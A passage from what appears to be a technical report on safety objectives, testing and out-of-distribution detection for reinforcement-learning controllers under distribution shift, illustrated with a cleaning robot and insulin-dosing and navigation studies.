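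With ε set at 0.01, the objective covers a floor on which every slide is 10 per cent longer. It also covers one on which 1 slide in 100 is twice as long, because a doubled slide has a cost of 1 and happens 1 per cent of the time. Near a live socket, the second floor could be far more dangerous. The firm should work out what its ε permits in physical terms, because an assessor cannot judge 0.01 on its own.

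The robot can learn such a policy without practising on dangerous floors. The training program collects data under normal conditions, then replaces the recorded next states with worse ones in its calculations. In simulated tasks, this made policies considerably safer under disturbance than standard safe learning did. Queeney and colleagues also let the worst case differ for each combination of state and action, an assumption known as rectangularity. This can make the policy more cautious than necessary, because polishing a real floor changes all of it in much the same way.

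Engineers who have some idea of which changes are likely can assign them probabilities. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) starts from a distribution over possible dynamics and gives more weight to the harmful ones. Suppose five kinds of floor are equally likely, and the robot's expected costs on them are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12. The average is 4, which meets a limit of 5, but the average over the worst two floors is 8, which exceeds it.

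They prove that applying this kind of weighting at every step is equivalent to taking the worst case over a set of altered probabilities. In the example, averaging over the worst two floors gives the same answer as letting any floor become up to two and a half times as likely as the engineers assumed. Domain randomisation, a popular method that trains a policy across many simulated environments, usually optimises the plain average and has no such guarantee. But the weighting only covers dynamics to which the engineers assigned some probability.

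### A duty to notice and respond

For conditions outside the domain, the firm can require the robot to notice that it has left and to do something safe:

P(safe response within t seconds | the system has left its domain) ≥ 1 − β

where β is the accepted chance of failing to respond in time. The objective also has to define the response. For example, the robot must raise its mop and stop within two seconds of the light falling below 50 lux, in at least 99 per cent of cases.

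The time limit has to fit the hazard. At 20 centimetres per second, the robot travels 40 centimetres in two seconds. If it is heading for a socket 60 centimetres away when the lights go out, it could get within 20 centimetres of it and still respond on time. The firm could require a faster response or keep the robot further from sockets in dim light.

A limit on false alarms is also necessary, because without one a robot could meet the duty by never leaving its dock. A detector's ability to recognise unfamiliar conditions needs its own evidence.

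### Two bounds on a tested failure rate

The firm may already have a tested failure rate and want to know how much higher the rate could be in use. Suppose the robot fails on 1 in 1,000 test runs. In the earlier symbols, the tested rate is R = Σ p(x)f(x) and the rate in use is Σ q(x)f(x). Both bounds below assume covariate shift, which here means that f(x) is the same in testing and in use.

If no situation is more than five times as frequent in use as in testing, then q(x) ≤ 5p(x) for every x, and

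Σ q(x)f(x) ≤ 5 × Σ p(x)f(x) = 5R

The failure rate in use is at most 5 in 1,000, and it can reach this bound. If kitchens make up 2 per cent of test runs, and the robot fails on 5 per cent of kitchen runs and never elsewhere, the failure rate in testing is 1 in 1,000. If kitchens then make up 10 per cent of runs in use, the rate rises to 5 in 1,000.

The bound is often loose, because failures rarely all occur in the situations that become more common. When the robot moved from corridors to kitchens, its time in kitchens rose fifteenfold, so the bound would have allowed the overall rate to rise from 1.4 to about 21 incidents per 1,000 hours. The rate rose only to 6.7.

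The other bound uses the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the differences between p(x) and q(x), ignoring their signs. It equals the total share of runs by which some situations have become more common. The rate in use minus the tested rate is Σ (q(x) − p(x))f(x). This sum is largest if the robot always fails in the situations that became more common and never fails in the ones that became rarer, which makes it equal to D. The rate in use is therefore at most

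R + D

If D is 0.02, the bound is 0.001 + 0.02, or 21 in 1,000.

This bound adds D to the tested failure rate, so it cannot fall below D however rarely the robot fails. If the firm improved the robot to one failure in a million runs, the bound based on frequencies would fall to 5 in a million, but the bound based on distance would still be just over 20 in 1,000. To reduce the distance bound to 2 in 1,000 for the original robot, the firm would have to show that D is at most 0.001. With twelve equally common kinds of situation, sampling error alone would make the measured distance at least about that large until the firm had recorded nearly two million independent situations.

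Setting separate limits for parts of the domain tightens the distance bound. If the robot fails on at most 5 per cent of runs in any situation, each run that shifts adds at most 0.05 expected failures instead of 1. The bound becomes R + 0.05 × D, which is 2 in 1,000.

Neither bound uses information about how the robot behaves in situations absent from the test. If a situation never occurred in testing, p(x) is 0, and so is five times p(x). The frequency bound therefore depends on the assumption that the situation never occurs in use. The distance bound covers new situations, but only by counting every run in them as a failure. If the firm moved the robot to a factory where every situation was new, D would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

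A change in dynamics also breaks the assumption that f(x) stays the same. The firm could apply the distance bound to whole runs instead, but small changes build up over a run. If the next-state probabilities differ by a total variation distance of 0.02 at every step, the distributions over 100-step runs can differ by up to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

Both calculations should start from the upper confidence bound on the tested rate. One failure in 1,000 test runs is an observed rate of 1 in 1,000, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 4.7 in 1,000. Multiplying that bound by five gives almost 24 in 1,000.

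### How current standards word the objective

Standards for vehicles and aircraft call for developers to define the conditions of use and argue that the system is safe under them, but mostly let developers set the numerical targets.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), from the American safety-standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* gives object detection as an example of the standard's approach. The standard does not require any particular sensor, but the safety case must contain a credible argument that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within its operating domain using the sensors it has. Under the standard, nobody is expected to intervene in normal driving, so the response to leaving the domain cannot depend on an alert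 driver.

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, such as a car whose working camera is dazzled by low sun. Its objective is the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in how engineers specified a function or in how well it performs. Developers set criteria for the risk they will accept, then evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. Possible remedies include restricting the function and handing over control.

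ISO 21448 covers both driver assistance and full automation. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the standard is insufficient for the higher levels of automation and recommends complementing it with UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a standard for automated driving systems.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, an older standard on malfunctions, to learned components. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast for the document to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. It therefore focuses on helping each project build its own safety argument, which the developer must re-evaluate periodically during operation. An annex in the August 2024 draft, which gives information rather than requirements,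 treats unfamiliar data and distributional shift as separate topics with separate remedies.

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and "operational design domain" for those in which its learned component works. For a landing aid, the operational domain includes wind and runway length, while the operational design domain of a neural network that processes camera images might include contrast and viewing angle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define these domains and trace one to the other. A firm that gets this step wrong could test the network thoroughly in conditions that do not match those in flight.

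In November 2025, EASA published a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

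| Document | Latest published version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Current |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | Second edition in preparation, at the working-draft stage since July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Not binding unless EASA adopts it |

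On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a fuller series on AI in road vehicles. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. A separate ISO project that began in June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, may help developers choose numerical limits. Until these documents appear, two firms can follow the same standard and accept very different amounts of shift, so an assessor has to look for the limits in each firm's safety case.

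### Objectives for the unforeseen

The main objection to robustness objectives is that people cannot specify changes they have not imagined. UL and ISO accept part of this objection. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to its lists of things to consider. ISO includes a separate evaluation of unknown scenarios because developers cannot list every danger beforehand.

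Supporters of safety cases reply that a case can be limited in scope. The firm lists the conditions in which the robot may work and requires it to stop in all others. If the robot may operate only around people and furniture it recognises, a dog, a balloon and a spreading patch of foam should all make it stop, without the firm having to think of each one.

Checking whether the robot is inside its domain works only when the robot can measure the condition that has changed. New polish can make the floor slippery without changing the time, the room, the light or the number of people, so the robot would still pass every check. The firm could add a short braking test at the start of each night, but only if somebody had thought about slippery floors.

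The firm can still estimate how much such gaps matter. Suppose a fraction u of the robot's hours fall outside the tested conditions, and the robot fails to notice in a fraction m of those hours. If it always stops safely when it notices and always breaches its limit when it does not, the chance of a breach in an hour is

(1 − u) × r + u × m

where r is the chance of a breach in tested conditions. The firm can estimate u from its records with a method called Good-Turing estimation. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the firm sorts 10,000 hours of operation by type of situation and 20 types appear only once, u is about 0.2 per cent.

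With r at 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 3 in 1,000 if the robot never noticed the new conditions, and about 1.5 in 1,000 if it missed a quarter of them. The estimate assumes that new situations keep arriving at the same rate and that the records show when one has occurred, so it would not include a change of polish that nobody recorded.

The reply is therefore good enough to defend a limited claim, but not a claim that the robot is robust to everything. A firm could also narrow the operating domain until its evidence covered it, then deny responsibility for every accident outside it. The top-level claim should therefore cover all the time the robot is switched on, including time outside its domain and the time it takes to stop.

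Stopping is also not always safe. An aircraft that meets unfamiliar conditions has to keep flying, so its fallback needs a wider operating domain than the learned system. The firm has to test the fallback in conditions where it does not trust the learned system.

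## Testing whether safety holds under shift

Evidence for a robustness objective has to come from conditions the system did not learn in. A firm can test the system on people or places the firm kept out of training, change a simulator in measured steps, run a program that searches for the most damaging changes, or test the real machine. These methods support different claims, so a good result from one cannot substitute for a result from another.

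### Patients kept out of training

Engineers make a held-out population by setting aside some members of a larger population before training starts. If they pick those members at random and nobody adjusts the system to suit them, the test results support a claim about other members of the larger population, but are no evidence about a different one. For example, a mopping robot that does well in ten held-out offices may still fail in a hospital.

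*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) examines whether learned policies for managing diabetes stay safe on new patients. The simulated patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin or a meal. It receives glucose readings and a record of recent doses and meals, but no measure of how strongly the patient's body responds to insulin, which varies from person to person.

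One study tested eight safe learning algorithms in three settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each algorithm was tested in each setting for three age groups, giving 72 combinations. Each policy learned from a single patient in one-day episodes, then treated the other nine patients in the same age group for seven days without further learning.

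The main measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The second is a risk index that rises as glucose moves away from healthy levels. It is about 8 at either end of the range, 12 at 200 mg/dL and 23 at 50 mg/dL, because low glucose is the more urgent danger. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety constraints. Averaged over the settings, the results were:

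| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
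| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both constraints on the training patients but violated both on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. PCPO failed on both groups, but its results hardly changed between them, so a safety case that reported only the drop would make the worst algorithm look the most robust.

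Among those seven algorithms, the rate of low-glucose events in unseen patients ranged from 7.8 to 13.4 per cent in type 1 diabetes, from 6.2 to 12.1 per cent in type 2 with a pump, and from 10.2 to 20.8 per cent in type 2 without one. These rates cannot be shares of time, because they do not add up to 100 per cent with time in range and the high-glucose rate. An assessor would need their exact definition before comparing them with a limit.

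Satisfying a constraint in training is therefore evidence only about the training conditions. The constrained algorithms limit an average cost over the situations that arise in training, and a different patient produces different situations. A claim that the policy satisfies its safety constraint is incomplete unless it specifies which patients it covers, and a claim about new patients needs results from patients outside the training set.

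The size of the drop is less certain to carry over to other systems. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient per group to imitate a shortage of data, and a policy trained on many patients might lose less. If the figures for the training patients come from one-day runs, the longer test may also account for part of the drop. But an average can hide a dangerous result for one patient. Eight patients at 85 per cent and one at 13 per cent would still average 77 per cent, so the objective should limit the risk to each patient as well as the average.

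### What filtering recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks the policy's recommendations during use. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose for up to two hours after each candidate action, using recent data to adapt the forecast to the patient. The shield makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate.

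Their headline result is that the shield raised time in range by 13 to 14 per cent for strong algorithms. These are percentage points, and they apply to type 2 diabetes with a pump. There, PPO-Lag gained 14.2 points to reach 93.0 per cent, and CPO gained 13.5 points to reach 95.1 per cent. The same algorithms gained 8.1 and 4.7 points in type 1 diabetes, and 4.5 and 5.2 points in type 2 without a pump.

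Eight algorithms were each tested in three settings, and the average results met both constraints in 2 of the 24 cases without the shield and 14 with it. These counts are approximate because the results for each setting do not average exactly to the overall figures in the table. They are still good evidence that the shield helped in the simulator, although ten cases did not meet at least one constraint even with it. The shield did little for PCPO because it can only adjust choices that the policy already proposes.

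A theorem supports the shield, but the theorem's main assumption is doubtful for some patients. The shield starts to act at 80 mg/dL, 10 above the low-glucose limit of 70. If the probability that the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 is at most α, any action the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 for the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. In the main accuracy test, forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 mg/dL. In another test, which split the results by patient group, the average error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes and 13 for adults. Some of those errors were harmless underestimates, but an average error of 30 makes a margin of 10 hard to justify for the children.

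The theorem also covers only permitted actions, but the shield makes risky actions less likely and does not rule them out. Kwon and colleagues switch off the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range caused repeated overcorrection. They acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and that real use would need clinical validation.

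### Changing the simulator in steps

In systematic perturbation, engineers vary a condition, such as floor friction, in steps and measure the failure rate at each step. The results support a claim about the simulated range they tested. They can also show where the system starts to become unsafe, which helps the firm set the limits of the operating domain. The results do not cover changes that the simulator leaves out or combinations of conditions that the engineers did not run.

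These tests should record both harm and useful work, because a system can avoid harm by doing nothing. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) does this for simulated tasks whose hidden physical properties lie outside the training range. It plots return against cost rate and reports that combining a safety-adjusted training objective with a shield kept a favourable balance of high return and low cost in every task.

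In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) changed the layout of obstacles around a four-legged robot. Ten times a second, their safety filter predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop, and corrects the planned command if the stop might lead to a collision within four seconds. The filter also runs during training, so the policy learns to choose commands that leave room to stop.

The robot trained on five simulated maps, each 15 metres square, with round obstacles of one size. Cinun and Hu tested it on three new simulated maps. The low-shift map had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map had narrower passages. The high-shift map added obstacles of other sizes, including a square one, and had even narrower passages. They ran each method for 500 episodes on each new map. They also tested some of the methods on two real courses, with 30 trials per method on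 each course. The table gives success rates for SAFTER and two earlier methods, SEA-Nav and CBF-RL, all with their safety filters on.

| Test | SAFTER | SEA-Nav | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | 99.7% | 91.2% | 84.8% |
| Low shift | 98.8% | 93.8% | 61.2% |
| Medium shift | 88.6% | 50.6% | 46.2% |
| High shift | 61.4% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Real course 1 | 73.3% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Real course 2 | 76.7% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

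None of SAFTER's runs on the new simulated maps ran out of time, so every failure was a fall or contact with an obstacle or wall. SAFTER failed in 1.2 per cent of runs under low shift, 11.4 per cent under medium shift and 38.6 per cent under high shift. If the safety objective allowed a 5 per cent failure rate, SAFTER would not meet it on the medium-shift and high-shift maps. To define an operating domain from these results, the firm would need to express each level of shift as something an assessor can measure, such as the narrowest gap in centimetres.

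A close variant of SAFTER also checks whether the robot can stop safely, but uses a slower calculation. It succeeded in 67.4 per cent of high-shift runs, slightly more than SAFTER, and in 75.0 per cent of medium-shift runs. The evidence for checking whether the robot can stop safely is therefore stronger than the evidence for SAFTER's method of checking.

The collisions do not contradict SAFTER's safety proof, which covers a simplified model in which the filter acts continuously. The real filter updates every tenth of a second, and a robot moving at its top commanded speed of 2 metres a second travels 20 centimetres between updates. The filter also checks the predicted stop only at selected moments. Cinun and Hu list further conditions outside the proof, including hidden or moving obstacles, arbitrary sensor noise, and errors in how the robot's body follows a command. They leave uneven ground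 and moving obstacles to future work.

### Searching for failures

Testing with random changes can miss a rare but serious weakness. Suppose the mopping robot averages 25 distance readings, and each reading has an independent random error of up to 2 centimetres in either direction. The errors mostly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by about 0.2 centimetres. A program that searches for failures could instead make every reading 2 centimetres too long as the robot approaches a socket. Each error is within the same limit, but the combined effect is about nine times as large.

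*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets up a search of this kind for simulated cars and drones. The attacker cannot see inside the controller but has 20 recorded episodes of its normal behaviour. The attacker uses these to learn a model of the safety constraint, an imitation of the controller and a model of how the vehicle moves, then uses all three to find small sensor errors that cause unsafe behaviour. The experiment also includes random errors of the same size, so that a tester can tell whether the search found a particular weakness or whether any error of that size would have caused problems.

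One confirmed failure refutes a claim that the system is safe throughout a stated range. It does not show how often the system fails, because the search deliberately looked for bad cases. Finding no failures is weaker evidence for the claim than a failure is against it, and its strength depends on how good the search is. The firm can test the search by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds.

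Developers sometimes object that the worst sensor errors would never occur in practice. This objection is reasonable if the claim is about accident rates and the firm has evidence of which errors do occur. It fails if the objective covers every error up to a stated size, or if somebody might tamper with the sensors.

### From the simulator to the machine

Held-out patients, altered maps and searches may all depend on the same simulator. If the simulator is wrong in a way that affects safety, all three can give the same false reassurance. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give a bound that relates the cost in a simulator to the cost in the real world:

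real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × W

Here γ is the discount factor. W is the average distance between the simulated and real next states, over the situations the policy visits in simulation. L is the largest change in expected future cost that a one-unit change in state can cause.

Suppose the simulator misplaces a robot by an average of 0.1 centimetres at each step, each centimetre of error can change the future cost by up to 2, and γ is 0.99. The last term is then 19.8. A policy with a simulated cost of 10 is well below a limit of 25, but the bound allows a real cost of up to 29.8. The simulation alone therefore cannot establish that the robot meets the limit, although the real cost may be much lower than the bound.

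L and W are difficult to use in a safety case because both depend on the real system, and engineers can estimate them properly only with real data. Instead of estimating them, *SPiDR* runs several simulators with different physical properties and adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions disagree. It reports that the resulting policies met their constraints on two real robotic platforms without further training. However, simulators can agree and all be wrong. If every simulator has a dry floor, they may agree closely about braking while the real robot slides on a wet one. The firm therefore needs evidence that the range of simulators includes the real conditions or comes close to them.

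A second simulator can expose some errors before anyone runs the real machine. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes a drone policy trained in one simulator and then tested in another with more detailed physics and separate flight-control software. Across 100 flights, the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests making obstacles larger during training to allow for the difference. This is sensible, but another flight could intrude further than the worst of these 100, and the retrained policy would need its own test.

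The researchers then flew a real drone on a tenth of the simulated test cases and recorded no intrusions. These flights support the claim that the sensors, software and motors worked together in those cases, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. If each flight had a one in ten chance of an intrusion, there would be a 35 per cent chance of seeing none in ten flights. An external motion-capture system also tracked the drone's position, so the result does not show that the drone could fly safely outdoors with onboard sensors alone.

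SAFTER's real-world trials are good evidence that it completes courses more often than its rivals, but they do not give a collision rate. It succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on the first course (73.3 per cent) and 23 of 30 on the second (76.7 per cent), while the best rival succeeded in 63.3 and 16.7 per cent. Cinun and Hu report only success rates for these courses, and an unsuccessful trial could have been a harmless time-out or a collision.

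Real trials also leave out the most dangerous conditions, because nobody should give a patient an overdose to see whether a policy recovers. Where engineers cannot remove the danger from a trial, the safety claim has to rely partly on simulation, supported by measurements of the simulator's accuracy in milder conditions.

### How a test can flatter a system

A developer can make almost any system look robust by choosing which conditions to change. SEA-Nav succeeded slightly more often on the low-shift map than on its training maps, but it failed all 500 runs on the high-shift map. A developer who reported only the first result could truthfully say that performance did not drop when the layout changed.

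The kind of change matters as well as its size. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests a method against changes to a simulated robot's body shape and to how it can move. The method was less sensitive to the changes in movement, but lost 42.1 per cent of its performance under body-shape changes labelled "easy". Performance means reward, so the drop does not measure harm. A label such as "easy" describes the tester's settings and may have little to do with how the system responds.

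The location of a change can also determine the test result. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds obstacles to a small grid that block the best route from training. If the obstacles were in an unused corner, the test world would still differ from the training world, but the agent could pass by repeating its old route.

Developers can also choose a measure that makes a system look safer than it is. Kwon and colleagues compared their forecasting shield with a shield based on fixed rules, similar to those in commercial insulin pumps. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 per cent, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0 to 14.2 per cent and time in range fell from 78.7 to 73.2 per cent.

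Choosing settings after seeing the results is a less obvious problem. In their main experiments, Kwon and colleagues chose the strength of the shield's penalty on separate validation data and then fixed it. In an extra test with patients who ignore some recommendations, they tried four strengths and reported the one with the highest average time in range. This is a reasonable way to explore what a shield might achieve, but the resulting estimate is too optimistic for a safety case. If four settings were equally good and their measured results varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the four would, on average, look about 2 points better than it really was.

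### Fixing the test beforehand

The firm can prevent much of this by writing down the test before anyone sees the results. For the mopping robot, the plan would state the range and step size for light and floor friction, which combinations to run, where the sockets are and how many runs to make. It would also specify the version of the policy, the shield settings, the measure of harm and the result that counts as a pass. The firm would then have to report the results for every condition in the plan, including the ones the robot failed.

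An independent test team adds protection because its members do not benefit if the system passes and can keep the test cases hidden. AMLAS already requires this separation for verification data. With SAFTER, a separate team could have designed the new maps from measurements of real buildings and revealed them only after the developers had finalized the policy. The team should also choose test conditions from the hazard analysis and operating records, so that the tests are relevant to actual use as well as difficult.

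Held-out cases stop being a valid test once developers use them to improve the policy. If a policy fails on nine held-out patients and the developers retrain it until it passes, those patients have influenced the design and no longer represent new patients. The test team then needs fresh cases. It can reduce how many it needs by telling the developers only which kind of hazard was involved in a failure, although they may then take longer to find the cause.

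Having a separate team run the tests does not correct a fault that both teams share. If both use the same simulator, the separate team can run thousands of new tests without discovering that the simulator's model of friction is wrong. A second simulator and measurements from the real machine are better protection against shared faults.

A plan written beforehand can also stop testers from following up on something unexpected. The firm should run the planned tests as written and give the test team extra time to search freely. It should use the planned results to estimate failure rates, and treat each failure from the free search as a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim in the safety case. The safety case must answer every defeater. For example, if the team finds that the robot mistakes a reflection in a wet floor for open space, the firm has to fix the fault or exclude those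 conditions, even if the robot passed every planned test.

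## Detecting unfamiliar conditions in operation

Where testing cannot cover every condition, the safety case relies on the mopping robot to detect unfamiliar ones and switch to its fallback, such as raising its mop and stopping. An out-of-distribution detector flags these conditions by scoring how much each input differs from the training data.

An input can be inside the operating domain and still be unfamiliar to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may contain too few pictures of the rare sign for the model to learn it. A check against the written list of operating conditions would pass the rare sign, so the car also needs an out-of-distribution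 detector.

### From an unfamiliar input to a safe stop

An alarm prevents an accident only if several things happen in sequence. For the mopping robot, the firm could write them as four claims:

- D1: Any unfamiliar condition that makes the robot dangerous changes something the detector receives.
- D2: The detector gives such conditions higher scores than familiar ones.
- D3: With the chosen threshold, the alarm goes off in at least 90 per cent of missions with unfamiliar conditions and in at most 5 per cent of familiar missions.
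- D4: After an alarm, the robot stops safely in at least 999 of 1,000 cases.

If each of four links worked 95 per cent of the time when the links before it had worked, the whole chain would work only 81 per cent of the time.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For D1, the firm can check whether the sensors measure the changes listed in its hazard analysis. A detector that receives only camera images may miss a slippery new polish. D2 needs recordings from conditions that the firm excluded from training, and D3 needs counts from whole missions. For D4, the firm can trigger the alarm at several speeds and distances from a socket, on both slippery and dry floors.

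The wording of D3 follows advice from Hodge and colleagues to state a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate instead of requiring "a robust OOD detector". D1 has a less obvious weakness. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) point out in *GalilAI* that a system can miss a change if its policy never takes it to the part of the environment that changed. For example, new polish in a kitchen the robot never enters does no harm at first, but it could if the robot later learns to clean there.

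### Disagreement as a warning

A common detector uses an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately. The team trains each model on a different random sample of the training data. In operation, every model predicts what will happen next, and the detector measures how far the predictions are apart. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test framework for such detectors, write the score as

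z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

where M is the number of models, ŝₘ is the next state that model m predicts and s̄ is the average prediction.

Suppose five models predict the mopping robot's stopping distance. On a familiar floor they predict 20, 21, 20, 19 and 20 centimetres, so the average is 20 and the variance is 0.4. In front of a patch of foam they predict 12, 30, 21, 8 and 29. The average is still 20, but the variance is 78. If the alarm is set to trigger when the variance exceeds 5, the foam triggers it even though the average prediction looks normal.

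*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the method's premise that models are less uncertain in situations covered by their training data. Training pushes the models towards the same output in those situations. The training data does not determine their outputs in other situations, so the models often disagree there.

However, the models may not differ on unfamiliar inputs. A neural network produces an output for any input, and training does not teach it to be less confident on inputs it never received. Five models trained on dry floors can therefore agree and all be wrong. On the new polish, they might still predict a slide of about 20 centimetres, with a score of about 0.4, when the robot actually slides 40. Adding more models trained on the same floors would not help much.

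A detector can instead compare a prediction with what happened. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, by Haider, Roscher and colleagues, presents PEDM, a detector that does this with an ensemble of models. Each model samples several possible next states, and the score is the distance from the real next state to the closest sample. PEDM would reveal the polish only after the robot had begun to slide, which may be too late beside a socket.

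Some detectors measure the distance from the current state to the nearest training states, while others compress and reconstruct an image, then measure the error. A third kind adds up small deviations over time, which works better for detecting slow wear than sudden faults. Each method misses some changes. For example, a distance measure misses a heavier box that looks like the ones in training, and a powerful image model may reconstruct an unfamiliar object well.

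### Two safety arguments from 2023

Two papers at the SafeAI workshop in 2023 tried to connect detectors of this kind to safety arguments for reinforcement learning. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, by Eilers, Burton and colleagues, used an ensemble of complete agents in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each agent trained for a million steps among ten randomly placed obstacles. The test scene had a line of familiar obstacles and one obstacle of a type the agents had never encountered.

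Eilers and colleagues let the agents vote on the next move and treated disagreement as uncertainty. This creates false alarms wherever two moves are equally good. On a diagonal from the goal, for example, half the agents may vote to go up and half to go right, though both moves are safe. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the ensemble's uncertainty in the same scene with a familiar obstacle in place of the unfamiliar one.

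| | Misses per 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 41.61 | None |
| Ensemble votes | 3.86 | 11.5% |
| Ensemble votes with the subtraction | 2.45 | 11.2% |

The paper's text reports an improvement by a factor of about 20 over no detector and 1.75 over plain votes, but the published rates give about 17 and 1.6.

They then used Goal Structuring Notation to diagram part of a safety argument that the remaining risk of a collision is low enough. The improved method would meet an objective of fewer than 3 misses per 1,000, but plain votes would not. They also list possible defeaters, such as an incomplete description of the environment or tests that omit rare cases.

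The results do not fully support that argument. Eilers and colleagues assumed that the agent takes another route and avoids the obstacle whenever the alarm goes off, so they did not test a fallback. They averaged over every position of the agent and the obstacle, although a real agent visits some squares far more often than others. The subtraction also requires replacing the unfamiliar object, which a detector in operation would first have to identify. Eilers and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable familiar scene to future work.

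The other workshop paper, *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is closer to an industrial use. Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues simulated a warehouse vehicle that steers by camera. The vehicle trained among blue and dark red obstacles, then drove among green ones of other shapes for 10,000 steps, or about 70 episodes. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, trained on 20,000 pictures of the familiar warehouse.

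Some crashes had high uncertainty scores, and few episodes without a crash did, but other crashes had low scores. In those cases, the vehicle may have hit a wall or made a mistake in a situation it should have handled, and the experiment could not separate these causes from detector failures. It also scored only the final moment of each episode, so a high score at impact does not show that an alarm would have come early enough to brake.

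Schmoeller Roza and colleagues call their work a position paper and list what a full safety case would still need, including a precise operating domain, far more tests and a fallback. They also suggest that if a model gives a 30 per cent probability that a situation is unfamiliar, the risk of failure from unfamiliarity should be below 30 per cent. That is true only if the 30 per cent is well calibrated. Disagreement among models and reconstruction error are scores, so a team would have to show how they relate to real frequencies.

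### Whether the alarm comes in time

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how much warning a fallback needs, which neither workshop paper did. They used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. In familiar conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs and never dropped the box dangerously. They then changed one thing at a time and ran the unchanged policy 100 times in each new condition. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

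They tested three detectors: one that measured the distance to the nearest training state, one that predicted sequences of states, and PEDM. They set each threshold so that 99 per cent of time steps in familiar runs would raise no alarm. A firm can always set a threshold this way because it has plenty of familiar data, but it has no complete collection of unfamiliar conditions from which to set the miss rate.

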